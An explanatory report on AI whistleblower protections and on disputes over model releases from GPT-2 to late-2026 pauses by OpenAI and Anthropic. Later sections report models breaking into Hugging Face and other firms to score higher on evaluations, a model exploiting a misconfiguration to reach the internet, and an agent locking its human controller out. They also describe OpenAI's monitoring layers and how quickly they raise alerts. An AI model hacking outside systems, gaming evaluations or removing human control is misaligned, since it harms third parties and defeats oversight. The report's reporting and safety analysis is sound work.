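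Legislators in California, the European Union and the U.S. Senate have each tried to fill part of this gap. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American state law that specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The EU relies on its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive, which also covers breaches of its AI Act. In the Senate, Republican Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill called the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025.

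| | Who is covered | What they can report | Does it protect a warning about a lawful but risky release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | A danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, or a breach of SB 53 | Only if the feared harm is that large |
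| **EU rules** | Current and former workers and contractors who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | No, but the AI Act makes some risky releases unlawful |
| **Federal bill (not yet law)** | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI, or failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" | Yes, if the danger is concrete and the company's response inadequate |

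SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give monthly updates to the person who reported, which meets part of the second Right to Warn principle. But its coverage is narrow. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for what they could disclose.

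### One employee and a risky launch

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that tests a new model and finds that, with some jailbreaking, it can plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Rivals have just launched strong models, so the company prepares to release its own with added safeguards that its staff think users can easily get around. In the original example, the company also misrepresents its test results. Suppose instead that it says nothing false, and an engineer on the testing team wants to warn the government.

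California's general statute probably doesn't protect her, because she can't name a law the company is breaking. SB 53 covers her job, but tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below its billion-dollar threshold, so she would need good reason to believe that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, perhaps by cutting off power to hospitals. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step might not qualify. A product manager who read the same test report would face another obstacle, because managing such risks isn't part of that job.

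An engineer in Paris who objected to a launch could ask whether it broke the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks those models pose. Knowingly using weak safeguards might breach that duty. If she had reasonable grounds to think it did, the EU's whistleblower directive would protect her even if she turned out to be wrong. It would not protect her if the company had met its legal duties and she merely thought it should have waited longer.

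The federal bill would suit the engineer best. She could take her concern to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a manager, and she would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The company would answer that it had done so by adding safeguards. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that the engineer would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and that no comparable federal law demands both. Their objection is strong in disputes over releases, because a company that releases a risky model has nearly always done something about the risk.

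The American bill wouldn't protect an employee who took a test report to a newspaper. According to Bullock and Arnold, it probably wouldn't cover highly speculative fears about the future either. Coxon's posts would fail on both counts, since he wrote for the public and mostly about what more powerful AI might do. EU law, however, can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act, or when the public is in imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues would add a similar rule to the American bill, which would bring it close to the fourth Right to Warn principle.

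### What the federal bill would pay

If the bill became law and the company fired the engineer, she could complain to the Department of Labor. If the department didn't reach a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to show only that her warning contributed to her dismissal. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, so a company couldn't require silence as a condition of keeping vested shares, as OpenAI did, at least for reports to the government.

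The bill is less clear about shares that haven't vested. If the engineer earned $300,000 a year and won after a year, twice her lost salary would be $600,000. If another $1 million in shares would have vested that year, and the court counted them as pay, she would get $2.6 million. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts haven't settled the question, and they want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also want courts to presume retaliation when a company acts against a whistleblower within 90 days, unless the company can show otherwise. That would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, where the objection and the dismissal were only weeks apart.

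Another gap in the bill affects outsiders who test models before release. A researcher at an evaluation organisation may work with a developer under an unpaid partnership, which makes her neither its employee nor its contractor. She would be one of the few people outside the company who could notice that it had published only the flattering results, but the bill might not protect her if she reported it.

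Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. The change of majority may not hurt this one, since three of its six original Senate sponsors were Democrats.

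Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff may have gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November. An employee who knew that Anthropic had misled investors about its safety tests could report that as possible fraud. But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might misjudge its models, so an employee who complained only that the tests were inconclusive would be reporting a risk the company had already disclosed.

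### What companies may reasonably keep secret

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did openly support one of these laws, SB 53. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because a training method can be worth billions of dollars and a resentful employee could hand it to a competitor and call it a safety warning. Some secrets also protect the public. An engineer who published her full test report could show attackers how to jailbreak the model, possibly before anyone had fixed the weakness.

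These arguments justify keeping technical details confidential, but not banning criticism, because a former employee can call a launch reckless without revealing how the model works. They also don't justify hiding a whistleblowing policy, since a rival couldn't use the rules for making a complaint to train a model. Yet when AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

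Secrecy is also harder to justify against a private report to the government than against a leak. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill strikes a sensible balance by protecting private reports but not leaks. Under the bill, the engineer could warn officials without informing rivals or attackers. For her warning to affect the launch, though, the agency would need the power to act before the release date and someone who could understand her test results.

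## Releases that staff objected to, and what followed

In the best-known release disputes from 2019 to 2025, employees, testers or a partner company raised a doubt, and the developer's leaders decided what to do about it. No American agency had the power to make that decision. The models have now been public long enough to compare some of the warnings with what happened.

### GPT-2 and the feared flood of fake text

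In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only its smallest version. The worries about this release came from the people in charge of it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive posts on social media.

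OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and studied the model with outside partners. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version changed its mind.

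No rival's launch was pushing OpenAI to release faster. Some researchers thought the company was overstating the danger. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, welcomed the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", MIT Technology Review reported. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was setting one.

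When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases.

This counts against the original fear, though not decisively. OpenAI released the version it feared most last, so nobody could learn from the smaller ones what the full model would have done in February. It also found text from larger models harder to detect, and conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. But anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and nobody has publicly traced a major disinformation campaign to it. The fear was probably premature rather than foolish, since OpenAI expected more misuse once models wrote more reliably.

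Staged release also requires a developer to keep secret whatever it has not yet released. Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, first letting people use the model on hosted computers. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Bing's chatbot and the test in India

In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was investing $10 billion in OpenAI and hoped chatbots would weaken Google's hold on search. Business Today (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch against rushing GPT-4 into Bing.

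Users soon found that Bing Chat insulted them, lied and sulked, especially in long conversations. Microsoft limited users to five messages per conversation and 50 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Business Today says Microsoft needed several months of extensive work before the chatbot could hold longer conversations without outbursts, and that it still often gave wrong answers.

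Some of this behaviour had appeared months earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that Ben Schmidt, who worked at the mapping company Nomic, had found a complaint on a Microsoft forum, apparently from November 2022, that described the same problems during tests in India and Indonesia. According to Semafor, the chatbot had told an Indian user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix the chatbot completely or remove it. The customer service representative who replied didn't seem to know what they were talking about.

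Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, first said the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with no complaints of this kind, but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If that is right, nobody with the power to delay the launch had heard these testers, so Microsoft didn't overrule them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defending early release by saying "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". But Microsoft had already tested its chatbot with real people in India, and such testing is useful only if somebody reads what they report.

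Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He said the board learned of the tests through reports of strange behaviour but did nothing to stop a wider launch. His account was secondhand. In the NZ Herald's reprint of the article, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model.

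Microsoft then changed its account. Shaw told the New York Times that some small tests had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. This settles the main factual dispute in Kokotajlo's favour, but it doesn't show that a review would have prevented the trouble in February. Microsoft says a safety review approved the GPT-4 technology before that month's launch, and the chatbot still misbehaved.

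OpenAI's directors cared most about what Altman had told them. In the winter of 2022, he told them the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the test in India. These details come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

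Toner made a broader accusation in an interview reproduced in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. The directors found out from Twitter about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

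The unapproved test was one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. He returned within days. Bret Taylor, the new board chair, replied to Toner that an outside law firm had found the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". Both accounts can be true, because a board can fire a chief executive it no longer believes without thinking any product is dangerous. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published the law firm's report.

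McCauley returned to the subject in court in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman. She described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the company as the stakes for safety rose, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told his directors about India. A remark in Toner's deposition may matter more for Bing. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as quoted by Lopatto (2026), which suggests that the board's approval didn't mean much in 2022.

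### Google's reviewers and Bard

When the Indian complaint became public, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Microsoft had ignored the signs and forced Google "to abandon their own caution". Google had been developing chatbots for years without offering one to the general public. It announced Bard in February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and opened it to the public in March.

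That April, The New York Times reported that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who ran the group that did such reviews, altered the two employees' document to play down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added to the list of risks. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders had then approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

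Bloomberg also obtained comments from employees who had tried Bard. One called it a pathological liar. Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw.

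The staff were right that Bard got facts wrong. An advertisement Google ran before releasing Bard to the public showed it making an error about a space telescope. But nobody has publicly linked an accident to its advice on diving or flying, perhaps because few people would learn either skill from a chatbot that Google labelled an experiment.

Two newspapers reported on the internal dispute, and Gennai confirmed that reviewers had raised risks, so the evidence of an objection is strong. There is weaker evidence that she hid those risks. Settling that question would require comparing the reviewers' draft with the version that reached senior management, and Google hasn't published either.

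### A week for GPT-4o, then days for o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. One said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it accepted that the launch had been stressful. An employee on the team responsible for catastrophic risks said the tests had taken one week. The employee said that this was enough time to finish them but wasn't the best way to do the work, and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

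The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a further analysis after GPT-4o's launch had found the model above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk slightly over the line between low and medium. Its rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models, so it could have launched GPT-4o on the same day even if it had known this result. The rushed tests may have missed a worse problem, but no known finding shows that they did.

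In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. OpenAI wanted to release o3 soon and gave some testers less than a week with it, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, and one called the shorter schedule "a recipe for disaster". OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

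The length of a testing period is a poor measure of how much testing was done. An automated test can run 10,000 requests overnight, more than the roughly 9,000 a person would make by trying 50 a day for six months. But automation helps mostly with dangers that someone already knows how to look for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. If people have to learn how a model behaves before they can find new dangers, a week of automated testing can't replace those two months.

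Both reports relied largely on unnamed people, so it is hard to tell how many objected and how senior they were. METR, one of o3's outside testers, made a mild form of the same complaint under its own name, saying it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and no disaster followed. That doesn't show that the testing was adequate, because when serious faults are rare, a company that halves its testing will still usually avoid disaster.

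### The update that flattered its users

Nine days after releasing o3, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days. This is the best-documented case of a release that testers had doubts about, because OpenAI soon published a detailed account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

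The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of truth or good sense. It began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI combines several scores called reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

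In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users score the honest answer 6 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight of the main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 65% | 35% | 7.3 | 7.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Honesty stays ahead after one change that takes 15 percentage points from the main signal, but flattery moves ahead after two such changes. An engineer who tested each change separately would have seen no reversal.

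OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour gave generally good results. Its safety tests, the only ones that could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of OpenAI's own guidelines for the model and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI then gave several candidate versions to a small share of users. One, known internally as HH, got the most favourable responses, and four employees told the New York Times that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

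The last check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behavior. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team thought HH seemed off. It flattered users extravagantly and did too much to keep them talking.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The difference matters because a company is easier to excuse for overriding vague unease than a specific diagnosis. The employees spoke months later, when they knew they had been right, but the Slack channel is a concrete detail that several people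 remembered. OpenAI may also have been describing only the formal test reports, which might not have mentioned the channel.

OpenAI's leaders chose to launch because users had liked the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had some sympathy with them. He estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release, and noted that people who sense something odd in a model often doubt their own judgement. But a trial that averages users' ratings will probably favour an update that makes 999 users in every 1,000 slightly happier and seriously harms the other one.

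The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. That week, OpenAI wrote of its decision to release HH, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the testers' doubts as a sign that the release was premature, and OpenAI's account supports that reading.

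Neither account says that a competitor's launch set the date. The update had no public deadline, so waiting another week would have harmed OpenAI little. The wish for growth probably still mattered, because by April 2025 the product team was judging ChatGPT partly by how many people returned each day or week. Employees could cite HH as evidence that companies are racing or that nobody understands the models, but it is better evidence for the second worry.

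Within days, OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, as the default in ChatGPT. GG also flattered people, though less, and Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

### Harm, lawsuits and an older warning

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so these crises should not be attributed to it. They are more relevant to GPT-4o as a whole and to the decision to go back to GG. A list of cases also can't establish how many crises ChatGPT caused, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

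Altman accepted that there could be "serious problems" for a very small share of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies have suggested that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

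By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One was brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide. They blame the design of GPT-4o and allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch before Google. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out, so his case isn't evidence of whether OpenAI should have listened to the testers who disliked HH. But it does bring the rushed tests of May 2024 before a court. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death and says it repeatedly urged him to seek help. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but the claim that this weakness caused a particular death remains an allegation.

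In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some users became dependent on their artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the New York Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

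After HH, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when it couldn't measure them precisely and users' ratings looked good. It also began testing for sycophancy before launches. The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. It flattered people less and resisted delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

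Some customers found GPT-5 cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had improved its tests by then, but the people who would have to act on the results still had a strong reason to prefer a model that users returned to.

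### Which warnings came true

Several of these disputes involved more than one prediction, and a single verdict on each launch wouldn't show which ones were right. For example, someone could be right that Bard was unreliable but wrong that its advice would get people killed.

| | The warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Borne out** | Microsoft was rushing GPT-4 into Bing | The chatbot insulted users, and Microsoft restricted conversations |
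| **Borne out** | Bard made false statements | Google's own advertisement contained one |
| **Borne out** | HH seemed off | OpenAI withdrew it within days and called the launch a mistake |
| **Borne out in part** | People could come to depend on chatbots and suffer for it | OpenAI acknowledged serious problems for some users, but the causes of individual deaths are in dispute |
| **Not borne out** | People would use GPT-2 for fake news and automated abuse | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
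| **Not borne out** | Bard's advice on diving or flying would kill or injure people | Nobody has publicly linked an accident to it |
| **Undecidable so far** | A week was too short to test GPT-4o | A later analysis changed one risk rating, but not enough to block the launch |
| **Undecidable so far** | Testing new models for only days would lead to disaster | No disaster followed o3, which was the likely result either way |

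This table doesn't show whether worried staff are usually right, because journalists look for warnings after a launch has gone badly and rarely investigate who objected to one that went well. Suppose a company plans to launch 100 models, 10 of which have a serious fault. Its testers object to 8 of the faulty models and 18 of the 90 sound ones, and the company releases all 100 models anyway. The public will probably hear only about the 8 correct objections and conclude that the testers are always right, although only 8 of their 26 objections (31%) were correct.

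Testers with that record would still be worth listening to. In the example, the chance of a serious fault is 2 in 74, or about 3%, when they don't object, and more than ten times as high when they do. If a week's delay reliably let the company find and repair any serious fault, it would be worthwhile whenever a faulty launch did more than about three and a quarter times as much harm as waiting.

Successful warnings can also be missing from the record. When a company listens and fixes a model, there may be no failure to report, and few people hear about a launch that didn't happen, as when Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022. This makes companies look more reckless than they are. OpenAI may also look worse than its rivals because more of its former employees have talked to reporters and a lawsuit made some of its internal disputes public.

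The best-known cases also involve faults that ordinary users could see for themselves. Users notice within days if a chatbot insults people, but a chatbot's help with a pathogen can go unnoticed for months. The testers' good record on Bing and HH is therefore weak evidence of how often their colleagues are right about catastrophic risks.

A company could remove much of this uncertainty by recording every objection before a launch, including the ones it overruled, and publishing what later happened with each model. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, but outsiders know what the testers thought of only one of them.

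## Models held back, and the dispute over unreleased models

In nearly all of those disputes, the developer released the model anyway. But a company's leaders sometimes hold a model back, and that decision is better evidence of how worried they are than any statement they sign.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had wanted to use the model for safety research first, and that it tries not to speed up the growth of AI capabilities. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by March 2023 Microsoft and Google had also opened chatbots to the public. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers that same month, because the gap between Claude and the models already in public use had narrowed.

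The wait gave Anthropic's researchers months with the model before any customer had it, and ChatGPT's launch didn't undo that. But holding Claude back could prevent a race only until another company launched. If each rival able to launch a similar product has a 10% chance of doing so in any month, restraint delays the race by an average of ten months with one such rival and less than two and a half months with five. Only the company that waits gives up the chance to be first. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he suspected the decision had been right but didn't think it was clear-cut.

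### Mythos Preview

According to Scientific American, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026 and restricted access to it, saying the model was too good at finding flaws in software.

Delaying a model's release while software owners repair the flaws it finds can do lasting good, even if a rival soon catches up. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws and the owners repair 100 a week. If a rival releases an equally capable model after eight weeks, the owners will have repaired 800, leaving 200 for attackers to find instead of 1,000. Holding back Claude in 2022 did not have this benefit, because it gave nobody anything to repair.

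Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that require companies to disclose information. In June, Amodei wrote that the experience with Mythos Preview showed such laws were no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

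Some researchers suspected that holding back Mythos Preview was a sales pitch. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had just filed for its share offering and that a recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Restricting a model advertises its power but also costs sales, and a company can be motivated by both caution and publicity. The decision is better judged by how many of the flaws found with Mythos Preview were still unfixed when comparable models arrived than by guesses about motives.

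### The break-ins of July 2026

Restricting customers' access does not prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is testing it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which had detected an intrusion into its data processing systems about a week earlier. Axios described the attack as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation and named another company, Modal Labs, alongside Hugging Face.

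Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,000 evaluation runs and said on 30 July that they showed Claude breaking into three organisations, which it didn't name. If each break-in came from a single run, one run in 47,000 involved a break-in. A developer that checked only 3,000 of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of finding any of the three.

Meta also disclosed, on 5 August, that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test that an outside firm had set up incorrectly. Google did not disclose until September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The four companies' tests therefore had a similar weakness, so carelessness at one of them can't fully explain the incidents.

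The victims had to deal with intrusions from experiments they had never agreed to join. OpenAI lost training time and later faced a lawsuit. California's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The other incidents were not necessarily attacks or as serious.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra six days later.

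On 6 September Pachocki promised in an essay for OpenAI that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Two weeks later, on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October with additional safeguards. EdexLive dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day halt ending on 1 October fits 20 September.

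During that halt, on 28 September, OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had voiced safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. This is one of the clearest examples of staff being able to stop a launch, but they objected just after a public embarrassment, when managers had strong reason to listen.

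Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter that OpenAI had released two successors, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November, so the public had waited about two months. Outsiders can't tell from the new version number whether OpenAI had fixed the fault in 6.1 or had decided to accept what remained of it. Mowshowitz quotes Sy Campos, a customer whose company was using a group of AI agents. Campos wrote that a cofounder's question about an old software flaw set off a content filter, which stopped the group's lead agent. An Astra 6.2 agent then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the cofounder out of his main means of controlling the group. This is one customer's account of a messy situation, but locking out the person in charge sounds a lot like unauthorized behaviour.

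### The November safety requirements

On 18 November OpenAI published the rules it had drawn up after these incidents. The main lesson it took from Hugging Face was that it can't rely on a sandbox alone. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and surrounds them with several separate barriers, which have to hold even if the model keeps trying to break through. When OpenAI's staff tested this by attacking their own research systems, they found previously unknown software flaws, EdexLive reports. The ban on live internet access will last until OpenAI thinks its safeguards justify lifting it. The drawback is that models learn to use the web partly by using it.

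OpenAI also monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring, in which probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full record and decide whether to alert a person.

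When OpenAI replayed the July attack through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying that attack, so the September incident was a fairer test. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Detecting an incident and getting a person to review it takes far longer, and a fast agent can do a lot in 18 minutes.

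On 16 November OpenAI also signed the agreements giving access to outsiders from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz lists the claims they will check, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that no model has attempted it during internal use. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These are the right questions to ask about a model that may never be released. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, but says they fall short of the access "like an employee's" that Altman promised in September, and he fears that OpenAI is backing away from that promise.

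### Anthropic's delay

METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

A few weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining the next Claude by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees who had been making models more capable or faster to run moved to safety projects. Anthropic is also setting up computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft. The delay will continue if Anthropic's progress doesn't satisfy Amodei by January,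 according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. Models already on sale stay available. Anthropic had kept launching models in the months before the pause, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to a CNN report in Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

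Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks looks smaller beside METR's estimate. A company that works twice as fast as last year for 46 weeks and stops for six still gets about 77% more done than it did last year. Anthropic isn't stopping completely, since its other research continues. Worry about risks did change a decision, but the change offset only part of the recent acceleration.

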